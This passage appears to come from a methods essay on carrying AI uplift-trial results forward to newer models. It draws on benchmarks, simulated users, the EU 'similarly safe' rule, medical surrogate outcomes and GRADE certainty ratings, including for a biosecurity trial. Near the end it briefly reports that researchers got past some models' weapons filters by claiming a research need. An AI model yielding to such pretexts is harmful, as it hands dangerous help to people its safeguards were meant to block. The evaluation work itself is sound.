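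The debaters could serve as a fairly stable comparison for future models. After two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them, they were only 1.0 point more persuasive, which could easily be chance. If human experts improve this slowly, a later team could test a new model against debaters of the same standard, if it could recruit them, and learn something from how the gap between the AI and the debaters had changed.

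When the team limited AI to messages of about 50 words, sent at the speed of a human typist, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from -1.7 to 1.6). Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI's advantage comes largely from how many factual claims it can fit into a conversation. If they are right, more capable models may not keep getting more persuasive at the same rate, because GPT-4o could already write much faster than any debater and people can absorb only a limited amount of information.

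The advantage also shrank with time. In September 2026 the team contacted participants from the first three experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. If every model's effect fades in the same proportion, the 1.59 points that a tenfold increase in compute added in the 2025 study would shrink to about 0.2 points after several months.

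### Predictions beyond the tested models

Suppose a trial randomly assigns people to three models that score 130, 140 and 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Compared with a control group, the models raise the success rate by 4, 7 and 10 percentage points. The effect therefore grows by 0.3 percentage points for each point on the index. A company then releases a model that scores 165. If this trend continues, the new model's effect will be 10 + (15 × 0.3), or 14.5 percentage points. If the benefit levels off after 150, perhaps because users now limit success more than the model does, the effect will still be 10 percentage points.

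The straight line passes through all three of the trial's results, and so does a line that goes flat at 150. The two predictions differ only for models above 150, which nobody in the trial used.

The usual confidence interval doesn't account for the possibility that the line bends. If each of the three effects has a standard error of 1 point, the 95 per cent interval for the new model is about 10.9 to 18.1. This interval excludes 10 only because the calculation assumes that the line stays straight. Four times as many participants would narrow it to between 12.7 and 16.3, but if the benefit had levelled off, the interval would still be centred on the wrong value.

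Real trials have the same limitation. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) checked whether a flexible curve predicted persuasiveness better than a straight line by leaving out one result at a time and predicting it from the rest. The curve did no better, which supports using a line for the models they tested. But most of the omitted results lay between others, so the check provides little evidence about a model with a hundred times more compute than any they tested.

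Some linear trends cannot continue indefinitely. For the translators, each tenfold increase in compute saved 12.3 per cent of the average time with AI, or about 51 seconds. If each further tenfold increase saved another 51 seconds, the average text would take almost no time after eight such increases, but the translator would still have to read it.

Merali nevertheless extends both slopes to models trained with 10³⁰ computing operations, about 100,000 times as many as the largest models in the translation study, which used around 10²⁵. From this projection, Merali forecasts that AI will raise American productivity by 6.9 per cent over a decade.

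The later study raises the forecast to 19.9 per cent. Merali starts with an 81.3 per cent gain in earnings per minute from using AI, then assumes that task times keep falling by 8 per cent a year. By the fifth year, which Merali uses to represent the whole decade, the gain has grown to 175 per cent. Multiplying this by the share of work exposed to AI (19.9 per cent) and labour's share of costs (57 per cent) gives the forecast. If newer models brought no further speed-up, the same formula would give 9.2 per cent, so more than half the forecast depends on task times continuing to fall.

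The starting figure is also doubtful. It is based on control-group earnings of $0.69 a minute, but that number is the constant from a regression and applies to one reference task. The group's actual average was $0.98, which makes the gain between 50 and 57 per cent. Average time fell by only about 6 per cent, from 1,600 to 1,499 seconds, which could easily be chance. Earnings per minute can rise much more than time falls because a few people who finish very quickly can greatly raise the average earnings per minute without changing the average time much.

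A slope is much more useful within the tested range. In the example, 8.5 points is a sensible estimate for a model that scores 145 but wasn't in the trial, if the users, task and interface are similar. The margin of error should be wider than the uncertainty in the line, because individual models can fall well above or below the line. The two versions of GPT-4o had the same estimated compute but were 3.50 points apart.

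The slope supports only a conditional claim about the model that scores 165, such as "about 14.5 points if the trend continues, and about 10 if it has levelled off". Researchers can partly check the trend by leaving out the strongest tested model and predicting its effect from the others. Here, extrapolating from the results at 130 and 140 correctly gives 10 points at 150. That is encouraging, but predicting the new model's effect means extrapolating by 15 index points instead of 10, into a range where users may respond differently.

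The better option is to extend the trial by recruiting new participants and randomly assigning them to the new model, the model that scored 150, or the control group. If the older model's effect is still about 10 points, researchers can add the new result to the original line with some confidence. If it has changed, then the users, the product or the control group's tools have probably changed, and researchers need to re-estimate the slope before using it again.

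## Carrying a trial result forward with benchmark scores

Recruiting people to try a new model takes months, while running a benchmark on it may take only hours. One shortcut, known as bridging, is to score the old and new models on the same benchmark and infer from the difference what a new trial would find. For example, suppose a trial found an uplift of 10 percentage points with a model that scores 80 per cent on a benchmark. If the next model scores 90 per cent, someone might conclude that its uplift must be above 10 points.

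That conclusion depends on three assumptions. The first is that the benchmark measures whatever limited people in the trial. If participants failed because they left information out of their questions, a benchmark that supplies all the information won't detect the problem. The second is that earlier models with higher scores also led to better human outcomes, which can only be established with trials of several models. The third is that the users, the product and its safeguards are similar enough to those in the trial. A new model that refuses half the relevant requests could score higher and still help people less.

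In both the Active Site and Oxford trials, high model scores did not carry over to the people using the models, so these assumptions can fail in practice.

### Surrogate outcomes in medicine

Medical researchers have long faced a similar problem with surrogate outcomes, which are quick measurements used in place of the outcome patients care about. For example, people with frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so many doctors assumed that encainide and flecainide, two drugs that suppressed those heartbeats, saved lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this around 1990 in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs could suppress. After about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

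The irregular heartbeats really did predict death. But the drugs also harmed the heart in a way that this measurement didn't capture.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out the condition a surrogate must meet to avoid this. A valid test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the real outcome. In practice, the surrogate has to predict the outcome and capture the treatment's whole effect on it. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received should not help them predict the outcome. The heart drugs did not meet this condition, because patients whose irregular heartbeats were suppressed were more likely to die if they were taking the drugs.

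For AI, the model is the treatment and its benchmark score is the surrogate. Prentice's criterion then requires that people do equally well with any two models that have the same score. Google's SymptomAI study suggests they may not. Its chatbot was more accurate with real users when it was instructed to keep asking questions, but a benchmark that supplied the full case at the start would probably have shown much less difference.

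A trial of one model can't test the criterion, because everyone in the AI group used a model with the same score. A trial of two models provides little evidence, since a straight line fits any two points perfectly. Medical researchers often compare many trials to see whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on patients. The closest equivalents in AI are the trials of 13 or 19 models, which cover only a few tasks.

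### Updated vaccines and new populations

Despite such failures, regulators accept some medical products, such as updated influenza vaccines, without repeating the full trials. The virus keeps changing, so the World Health Organization recommends strains for the vaccine twice a year. A trial of whether each new version prevents illness would finish too late to be useful.

Regulators instead rely heavily on what they know about antibodies. Researchers have linked an antibody level of 1:40 on a standard test to a roughly 50 per cent lower risk of influenza among adults. Until the mid-2010s, European regulators required manufacturers to check antibody responses to each year's updated vaccine in small groups of younger and older adults. American regulators accept routine strain changes without new clinical trials.

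This is reasonable because the manufacturer changes the strains but keeps the same production process, dose and basic mechanism, and has decades of experience with earlier versions to draw on. Even so, the vaccine's protection varies. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that it was 60 per cent effective in 2010–11 but only 19 per cent effective in 2014–15, when many of the circulating viruses no longer matched the vaccine and a good antibody response to the vaccine strain gave little protection against them.

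A second practice deals with new populations. ICH E5, a guideline that drug regulators and companies agreed on in 1998, applies to drugs tested in one region and proposed for use in another. The new region's regulator may ask for a bridging study, a smaller study that shows whether the original results apply there. The guideline covers biological differences, such as genes and body weight, and differences in diet and medical practice.

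How much evidence the regulator needs depends on the drug. If the body processes it predictably and there is a wide gap between the effective and harmful doses, the original trials may be enough. If the main doubt is about the dose, a short study of a well-understood measure such as blood pressure may settle it. A drug from an unfamiliar class, or one that doctors in the new region would use very differently, may need another controlled trial.

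| | Influenza update | ICH E5 | New AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The strains in the vaccine | The patients and their medical care | The model, often with the product and users' experience |
| What stays much the same | Production process, dose and mechanism | The drug | Sometimes the task and the type of user |
| Quick evidence | Antibody response | A short study of dose or effect | Benchmark scores |
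| Prior knowledge | Antibody levels linked to protection, and decades of use | How the body processes the drug, and what might alter its effect | Trends across models for a few tasks |

AI has no real equivalent to this prior knowledge yet. The two versions of GPT-4o in the persuasion study showed that an update under the same model name can be a much larger change than a new influenza strain.

AI researchers could still copy ICH E5 by matching the size of the new study to the main source of doubt. For the Kenyan tool, the main doubt is whether officers will follow the advice, so a small study of how often they follow a new model's advice would be more useful than another medical benchmark.

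### Reusing the cases from an old trial

In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst (2025) propose a way to reuse old trial results without relying on a benchmark score to predict what happens to people. The method is for tools that help professionals make decisions, such as an alarm that warns doctors about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Researchers run the new model on the patient data recorded in the old trial. If it gives the same output as a tested model did for a similar patient, the old results are evidence of what would have happened with the new model. If no tested model gave that output for such patients, the trial can't show what would have happened.

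The method relies on several assumptions. The trial must have randomised groups of users, such as hospitals, to different models or to no model. A model can affect patients only through its output for each case and through its overall performance, which influences how much users trust it. For any output, better overall performance must never make the outcome worse. The outcome must have a known minimum and maximum, such as 0 for death and 1 for survival. If there is also a neutral output, such as no alarm, after which doctors act as they would without the tool, researchers can use data from the control group.

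Suppose the old and new models give the same output for 80 of 100 patients, and treatment succeeds for 60 per cent of those 80, or 48 patients. With the new model, treatment could succeed for none of the other 20 or for all of them, so its overall success rate is between 48 and 68 per cent. If the control group's rate was 50 per cent, uplift could be from minus 2 to plus 18 percentage points. A larger trial would make the 60 per cent figure more precise, but would not reduce the uncertainty about the other 20 patients.

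The 68 per cent limit also holds only if the two models have the same measured performance. If the new model performs better, which is often the reason for an update, doctors may trust it more and act on its alarms more often. Under Chen and Oberst's assumptions, this extra trust can only help, but there is no limit on how much. If all 80 matching outputs were alarms, the range would widen to 48–100 per cent. If 50 of the 80 were "no alarm" and the success rate was 60 per cent for both kinds of output, the range would be 48–80 per cent, because extra trust makes no difference when there is no alarm.

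Chen and Oberst prove that narrowing these limits requires further assumptions. One such assumption is that an alarm can harm a patient only by reducing trust in the tool. That might be reasonable for some alarms, but not if a false alarm leads to a risky treatment.

They illustrate the method with a simulated trial of two alarm models and a control group. There are four equally common types of patient, and the two new models raise alarms for different types. The paper's inputs give the following results if chance variation is ignored:

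| Model | Accuracy in predicting disease | Patients who survive | Limits inferred from the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarms (control) | 32.5% | 30.0% | Tested directly |
| First trial model | 42.5% | 43.6% | Tested directly |
| Second trial model | 37.5% | 56.9% | Tested directly |
| New model A | 47.5% | 71.1% | 70.4–82.5% |
| New model B | 62.5% | 48.1% | 36.1–62.5% |

Model B is the most accurate, but many of its alarms are for patients who are obviously at risk and whom doctors may already be watching. Model A raises alarms for patients who benefit more. Someone choosing by accuracy would pick B, but the limits correctly show that A is better, because A's lowest possible survival rate is above B's highest.

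The simulation shows well how a benchmark can mislead, but Chen and Oberst built it to satisfy their own assumptions and did not apply the method to a real trial. They recommend including several models in future trials, partly because this allows some checks of the assumptions. For instance, if two models give the same output for a group of patients, those patients shouldn't do worse with the better-performing model. Passing such a check wouldn't prove the assumption holds for a later model. The method also can't account for doctors becoming more skilled with AI, or for better tools in the control group, after the trial ends.

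### Why conversations are harder

An alarm has only two possible outputs, but a chatbot can word the same advice in many ways, and even the same model will often word its answer differently if asked twice. If the old and new chatbots gave identical replies in 1 per cent of cases, and 60 per cent of those cases succeeded, the new model's success rate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 99.6 per cent.

Researchers could sort replies into broader categories, such as whether the chatbot mentioned a relevant illness. Far more outputs would then match, but researchers would have to assume that differences within a category don't matter. A reply that clearly identifies the correct illness and one that lists it among several wrong ones would fall into the same category, though they could affect the user very differently.

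A user's later messages also depend on the chatbot's earlier replies. If the new chatbot had asked about the user's symptoms where the old one suggested an illness, the user would have replied differently, and the trial data can't show how. Chen and Oberst's method assumes that the input is the same whichever model receives it, so it applies at most to the first reply.

The green, yellow and red signals in the Kenyan tool are closer to what the method requires. Researchers could run a new model on the officers' saved notes and compare the colours. But officers also saw written advice, so they might respond differently to the same colour if the new model's advice explained it better.

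### Benchmark scores and real users

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) directly tested whether benchmark scores predict how well people do with a chatbot. They took 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. GPT-4o and the smaller Llama-3.1-8b answered each question 50 times. People recruited online then answered the same questions with one of the two models, and earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

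Under a common scoring method, in which the model replies with only the letter of its answer, the models' accuracy differed from the users' by 21 percentage points on average. Letting the models answer in their own words reduced the average gap to 10 points. How researchers run a benchmark can therefore greatly affect attempts to carry a trial result forward with its scores.

Even with the better method, the correlation between the models' and users' accuracy on individual questions was only about 0.45. If users had been exactly as accurate as the models, chance variation would still have left a correlation of 0.88 to 0.94. The correlation with users' improvement over working alone was about 0.26, which is more worrying for bridging because improvement is much closer to uplift than overall accuracy is.

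When the models were tested without users, GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama. Its lead was 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 points among those who first tried each question themselves. The benchmark ranked the models correctly, but its gap between them was roughly three to five times as large as the gap among users.

The conversations help to explain this. Users entered the question almost word for word, got an answer and submitted it in only 34 per cent of them. Chang and colleagues also looked at questions that GPT-4o always got right on its own but that users got wrong with its help. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in just 36 per cent of those conversations, so most of these users hadn't ignored a correct answer. Many had asked a related but different question, often leaving out essential information. But users sometimes caught the models' mistakes,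 especially Llama's, which helped to narrow the gap.

Two models from 2024 can't show how scores relate to human outcomes across models in general. The task was also unusually favourable to the benchmark, because users had the exact question in front of them. In everyday use, people have to describe the problem themselves, so I expect benchmark scores to be an even worse guide there.

### Simulated users

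When benchmarks leave out the user, researchers can have another language model play that part. Chang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o as the user. The simulated users' accuracy correlated at about 0.4 with real users' accuracy, lower than the correlation when the chatbots answered the questions alone (0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for Llama). After training on real conversations about some of the questions, the simulator reached 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Llama on the rest. For Llama, that is barely better than the chatbot alone. The training conversations also came from the same two chatbots used in the test, so the test doesn't show whether the simulator could predict results for a new model, which it would have to do to carry a trial result forward.

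*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and retail customers. The agent, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6 per cent of the 165 tasks when real people played the customers. It completed more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8 per cent.

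Simulated customers made the agent's job easier by being polite and giving plenty of information at the start. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1 per cent of its messages were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic customers, except within OpenAI's GPT series. In a small experiment, Zhou and colleagues told a simulator to behave more like the people in their study. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

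The automatic scoring also often disagreed with people's own judgements. Of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, participants considered 70.6 per cent successful. Of those it marked as successes, they considered 33 per cent failures or only partly successful. A realistic simulator would not fix this, because the problem is how the benchmark defines success.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used 18 retail tasks from the same benchmark, with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose the tasks so that the average success rate with simulated customers was 50 per cent. With American participants it was 45.2 per cent, but the averages were close partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, but only 39.0 per cent of the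 time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 per cent.

How the team chose the tasks probably explains some of the first difference. Five failed attempts at a task could still be followed by a success on the sixth, so the true simulated success rate for those tasks was probably above zero. This doesn't explain the shortfall on the easier tasks nearly as well.

The results also varied between groups of users. The agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulation was less accurate for the second group. Differences between young adults in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were smaller and not statistically significant. A link between benchmark scores and trial results that holds for one group of users may therefore fail for another, even with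 the same model and tasks.

Upgrading the simulator can also raise an agent's score when the agent hasn't changed. When Seshadri and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer, the same agent's success rate on the full set of retail tasks rose from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent. A team that updated its agent and simulator together could wrongly attribute such a gain to the agent.

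*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews research that has also used simulated participants to replace entire experiments in social science. Simulated and human effect sizes had a correlation of roughly 0.85 in one set of studies and 0.5 in another, but the simulations exaggerated the effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of effects that weren't significant in people.

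That is a serious problem for anyone hoping to update a trial that found no clear uplift, because a simulated trial of a newer model might find an effect even if nothing had changed for real users. At a minimum, the team should first simulate the old trial and check that the simulation reproduces the original result, which the Oxford team's simulated patients would not have done.

Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of both easy and hard tasks. This seems a sensible compromise, because it costs much less than a full trial and would show whether the simulator had at least ranked the models correctly.

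### The European Union's rule on similar models

The European Union already allows a limited form of bridging. Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety chapter covers large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the European Commission describes it as relevant only to a small number of providers of the most advanced models. The chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets lighter requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

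The earlier model must first qualify as a safe reference model for the risk in question by meeting three conditions. First, it must either have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment, with its risks found acceptable and the report received by the EU's AI Office. Second, the provider must know enough about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

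The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The provider doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- Its scores on all relevant lightweight benchmarks, which must be at least state of the art, are no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
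- There are no known differences, for example in design, tools or safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The provider must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and missing information, and must explain in its report how both models meet the conditions.

If a model qualifies, its provider doesn't have to get an independent external evaluation for that risk or give outside evaluators free access to study the risk after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can skip the routine six-monthly updates to its report. The code also exempts providers from publishing a summary of the report for similarly safe or safer models. The provider still has to carry out its own full risk assessment before release, but needn't repeat earlier parts of that model's assessment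 that are still appropriate.

Using this rule is much more cautious than using a benchmark to predict how much more a stronger model will help people. The rule mainly covers models that score no higher than the reference model, so a provider generally can't use it to apply a reassuring result from an old trial to a clearly more capable successor.

Even this cautious version depends on the assumption that a model with equal or lower scores won't help people more. Yet Command R+, the weakest of the Oxford trial's models at naming conditions on its own, did no worse than the others in conversation. Two models can also both score close to 100 per cent on a benchmark and still differ in ways that matter to users. The condition about other known differences should catch some of these cases, but only if somebody has looked for those differences.

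A model can also lose its status as a reference model because of new evidence, such as a later trial showing that it gives novices dangerous help. The provider then has six months to find another suitable reference model or complete everything it had skipped. If the evidence seriously undermines the case that the newer model's risks are acceptable, the provider must also update that model's report within a reasonable time.

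## Rating certainty when the tested model is not the model in question

Benchmark scores, trends across models and reused trial data all leave a gap between the models researchers tested and the ones people use now. GRADE gives reviewers a standard way to rate how much that gap weakens a conclusion. Health researchers founded the group behind it in 2000, and over 110 organisations use it, according to *GRADE Guidelines 30* by Brozek, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues. There doesn't appear to be a published GRADE rating of an uplift trial yet, so the ratings of one trial below are only an illustration.

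The scale has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. As Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, explain, evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Reviewers then take off one or more levels if they have serious doubts of any of these five kinds:

- **Risk of bias:** flaws in the way researchers ran the trial could have distorted its result.
- **Inconsistency:** trials disagree and nobody can explain why.
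- **Indirectness:** the people, intervention, comparison or outcome in the trial differ from those in the question.
- **Imprecision:** the data leave a wide range of possible effects.
- **Publication bias:** other results may exist that nobody has published.

The rating belongs to a particular claim, so the same trial can provide high certainty for one claim and very low certainty for another.

### Stating the claim

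GRADE users first specify the population, intervention, comparison and outcome they want to know about. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) calls this the target and defines indirectness as a mismatch between the target and the best available evidence. Users compare the target with the trial as it was carried out, even if the researchers had planned it differently.

Small differences in the effect being estimated can matter a lot. A European trial of more than 84,000 people randomly invited some of them to have a colonoscopy. The invitation cut the risk of bowel cancer by 18 per cent, or about 2 cases per 1,000 people over ten years. But many people ignored the invitation, and an analysis of the Norwegian participants estimated that actually having the colonoscopy cut the risk by 45 per cent, or about 6 cases per 1,000. A health minister deciding whether to fund invitations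 needs the 18 per cent figure, while a patient deciding whether to go needs a figure closer to 45 per cent.

The Active Site laboratory trial, in which novices attempted the steps for producing a harmless virus, has the same ambiguity. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI used from almost none to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process). The trial is therefore direct evidence about giving novices access to AI, but only indirect evidence about what a novice who used it well could achieve, which probably interests a security agency more.

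The target also depends on who is asking. Independent systematic reviewers can choose a question that fits the available trials, so indirectness is seldom a serious problem for them. Guideline panels have to answer the questions doctors and patients have now, even if the best evidence fits them poorly. Anyone deciding how to release or regulate a current AI model is in the same position as a guideline panel.

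### Where an older model enters

*GRADE guidelines* (Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues, 2011) describes four sources of indirectness. The people, intervention or outcome studied can differ from those in the question, or there may be no study that compares the two interventions directly. When a trial tested an older AI model, the difference is mainly in the intervention.

Guideline panels in diabetes care have faced a closely similar problem with continuous glucose monitors. These reached the American market in the late 1990s with sensors that lasted a few days. Sensors now last weeks or months, and some monitors control an insulin pump. Panels have had to choose between excluding studies of obsolete monitors and including them but rating the evidence as less certain. Excluding every trial of a superseded AI model would remove most of the evidence, so lowering the certainty rating is usually the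 only practical option.

The comparison often goes out of date too. According to *Core GRADE 5*, there is a substantial likelihood that reviewers will need to rate down certainty when a trial compared the intervention with an inferior older alternative. An AI trial whose control group used an ordinary 2024 search engine now has this problem, even if that was a good choice at the time.

Differences between users are harder to judge. In medicine, reviewers rarely rate down certainty because the patients studied differ from those in the question, since the relative effects of treatments tend to be similar across groups. Nobody has shown that the same is true of AI, and in Merali's translation trial better models saved slower translators far more time than faster ones. Hong and colleagues checked whether AI's effect on participants' ability to grow cells varied with their prior experience of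 AI. They found no clear sign that it did (p = 0.12), but with 153 participants they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Comparing two models through separate trials adds another problem, because neither trial tests the models head to head. Anthropic's uplift ratios, for example, compare each model with a control group and only indirectly with the other models. Under the 2011 guidance, raters lower certainty by one or two levels for such comparisons, depending on how much the trials' participants, measurements and methods differ.

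### Inconsistency or progress

If trials have tested both old and new models, reviewers can check whether the results differ, and under GRADE they treat any difference as possible inconsistency. If every trial tested an old model, reviewers have to reason about how a new model would perform, which Guyatt and colleagues describe as less secure.

Disagreement between trials of different models could mean that the evidence is unreliable or that the models have improved. *Core GRADE 3* (2025) has criteria for deciding whether a difference between subgroups is credible. A comparison within one trial is more convincing than one between trials. Chance should be an unlikely explanation, and researchers should have predicted the difference and its direction as one of only a few hypotheses. If the difference is credible, reviewers summarise and rate each subgroup separately; otherwise, they assess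 all the trials together.

METR's two developer trials meet the criteria only in part. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI in the first trial and 18 per cent less time in the second. Chance is a fairly unlikely explanation for this change (p is about 0.02, assuming the estimates are independent). Becker and colleagues had also said in advance that later models might well speed developers up, though not as a formal hypothesis. But the comparison is between trials, and the pay, the projects and developers' willingness to submit tasks also changed. Reviewers could reasonably report the two periods separately, provided they didn't attribute the whole difference to the models.

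Pooling the trials would be worse. A standard meta-analysis gives more weight to the more precise estimate, so the pooled result would be that tasks take about 9 per cent longer with AI. That figure does not describe the effect of the tools from either early or late 2025.

The persuasion study with two versions of GPT-4o is stronger evidence of a real difference between models because it tested both versions. This is another reason for trials to include several models.

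Reviewers should also decide how to group the models before they see the results. Otherwise they can too easily dismiss an unwelcome finding because the model was old, while accepting a welcome one from a model of the same age.

### Three claims from one trial

The claims rated here all concern novices like those in the Active Site trial, who have eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. The models have no safety classifiers, the control group can use the internet but not AI, and the outcome is whether participants complete the core sequence of three tasks. A "large gain" means at least 10 percentage points. A reviewer who chose a different threshold could reach different ratings.

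| | Mid-2025 models gave no large gain | Late-2026 models give no large gain | Late-2026 models help at least as much as mid-2025 ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | High: randomised trial | High: same trial | High: same trial, used as a minimum |
| Risk of bias | No change: assessors didn't know who had AI | No change | No change |
| Inconsistency | No change: no comparable trial disagrees | No change | No change |
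| Indirectness | No change: participants used these models | Down two: newer models could produce the gain the claim denies | Down one: progress favours the claim, but no trial has tested it |
| Imprecision | Down one: only nine people finished | Down one: same reason | Down one: the size of the minimum is unclear |
| Publication bias | No change: registered in advance | No change | No change |
| **Illustrative rating** | **Moderate** | **Very low** | **Low** |

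The trial's conduct gives little cause for concern about bias. An independent statistician handled the randomisation, and only two coordinators knew which group each participant was in. The coordinators collected the samples and mixed them before anyone assessed them. Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for the virus task to a fifth of its original level after the trial, but before learning who had used AI. Four people in the control group admitted to occasionally using AI, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. Participants inevitably knew whether they had AI, which could have affected their effort. A stricter reviewer might lower the certainty rating by one level for that reason.

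Whether to lower the rating for imprecision is less clear. The AI group's completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the control group's, with an interval from about 10 points lower to 7 points higher. This excludes a gain of 10 points, but the interval would have reached just past 10 if two more people in the AI group had finished. If "large" instead meant a doubling of the success rate, the trial couldn't exclude a large gain, and lowering the rating by another level would leave the claim about mid-2025 models at low certainty.

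Certainty in the claim that late-2026 models give novices no large gain drops two levels for indirectness. Guyatt and colleagues mostly reserve a two-level reduction for surrogate outcomes, so using one here needs a good reason. In this case, more than a year of new models and products separates the trial from the claim, and any improvement in how much they help novices makes the claim less likely to be true. Hong and colleagues themselves expect novices' ability to get help from AI to change.

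Progress threatens the claim that late-2026 models help at least as much as mid-2025 ones less, so its certainty rating drops only one level for indirectness. The claim is also much less informative, because the trial can't establish that mid-2025 models helped at all with the full sequence. Late-2026 models could help at least as much and still help very little. Reviewers could also defend a different rating. Someone interested only in whether newer models are at least as good might ignore the uncertainty about how much mid-2025 models helped and stop at moderate. Someone else might object that nobody randomly assigned people to old or new models, start at low as GRADE does for non-randomised evidence, and end at very low.

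Publication bias matters more for the wider evidence on biological risk than for this trial. The most alarming results in research on biological risk may stay secret, whereas reviewers in medicine usually worry that disappointing results go unpublished. Active Site's advisory board weighed the ethical risks of publishing before it authorised the paper, and it might have decided differently if AI had helped novices a great deal. A review of only the public trials could therefore underestimate uplift.

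All three ratings would also be lower for claims about real weapons, because completing the trial's tasks is a surrogate outcome for those claims. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the steps as separate tasks.

### Why findings of no uplift age faster

The last two ratings differ because an increase in uplift can overturn a finding that uplift is below a threshold, but not a finding that it is above one. Suppose two trials tested an old model, and the threshold for concern is an uplift of 10 percentage points. One trial found an uplift of 20 points, with an interval from 13 to 27, and the other found 2 points, with an interval from minus 5 to 9. If a newer model adds an unknown amount to each, the first trial still supports the conclusion that uplift is above 10 points. The second trial's conclusion that uplift is below 10 is much less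 secure, because an increase of 1 point would bring the top of the interval to the threshold and an increase of 8 would bring the best estimate there.

GRADE already has a similar rule for flaws that can only make an effect look smaller. In trials of kidney cancer drugs, patients whose disease worsened on interferon-alfa could switch to sunitinib or a related newer drug, which made the two groups' results more alike. Patients who began on the newer drugs still did better. Guyatt and colleagues see no need to rate this evidence down, because the advantage would have been larger without the switching. If the groups had done equally well, nobody could have known whether interferon-alfa was as good or switching had helped the patients who started on it.

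The same reasoning can sometimes strengthen a finding of no effect. SUPPORT Summaries' *Judgements about the quality of evidence* explains that if all the plausible biases would exaggerate an effect, and a study still finds little or none, reviewers can be more confident that there is no important effect. Active Site gave its AI group models without classifiers, which should have helped the participants. Its result is therefore somewhat stronger evidence that the public chatbots of mid-2025, which refused some requests, gave similar novices no large gain. This reasoning doesn't extend to later models, whose improvements may outweigh any help that came from removing the classifiers.

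### Where the asymmetry fails

The argument assumes that more capable models help people at least as much as weaker ones. This is likely over several generations but not guaranteed from one release to the next. In Anthropic's planning trials, for example, people did no better with Claude Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5.

Stronger safeguards can quickly make a finding of uplift out of date. If an old public chatbot raised success by 20 points and its successor refuses most of the relevant requests, the uplift could fall below 10 points on the day the successor is released. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, notes that several developers added filters in 2025 to stop their models from helping with weapons. It also reports that researchers got past some filters by claiming to need the information for legitimate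 research. Reviewers should therefore rate claims about public products separately from claims about models without safeguards, because better filters don't affect the latter.

A medical example shows how a positive trial finding can stop applying. Trials in 2020 and 2021 found that certain antibody treatments reduced deaths from Covid-19. In the omicron variant, the part of the virus that the antibodies attached to had changed, and laboratory tests showed that the treatments worked much less well against it. Although nobody had run a new trial, a World Health Organization panel concluded that the original trials had become very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against the treatments.

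Reviewers of AI could use quick tests in the same way. If a new chatbot refuses nearly every request that helped participants in the old trial, and the refusals are hard to get around, reviewers have good reason to stop relying on the earlier finding of uplift. Withdrawing such a claim takes much less evidence than predicting how large the uplift from a new model will be.

**Changes to the product** can increase or reduce how much the AI helps people. An assistant that carries out long tasks by itself might help novices more than a chatbot does, while a simpler interface might remove something participants relied on. Unless reviewers have a good reason to expect one or the other, they should lower their certainty in both positive and null findings.

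**Better tools in the control group** reverse which findings go out of date. As search engines gain AI summaries, a model's uplift over search can shrink even if the model hasn't changed. A finding of uplift may therefore go out of date while a finding of no uplift still holds.

GRADE users have dealt with this problem by treating the old result as an upper limit. Reviewers wanted to compare burosumab, a drug for a rare bone disease, with standard treatment, but the only trial compared it with a placebo. They treated the drug's benefit over placebo as the most it could add to standard treatment, and lowered their certainty rating by one level. Similarly, a model's uplift over search without AI is probably the most that the same model adds to search with AI.

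A shrinking uplift can be misleading for questions about danger, however, because people with the model are just as capable as before. A government worried about misuse should look at the success rates themselves.

### If every rating is low

A reviewer who applies these rules consistently will rate most claims about current models low or very low. A reader could object that the scale then can't help anyone choose between those claims.

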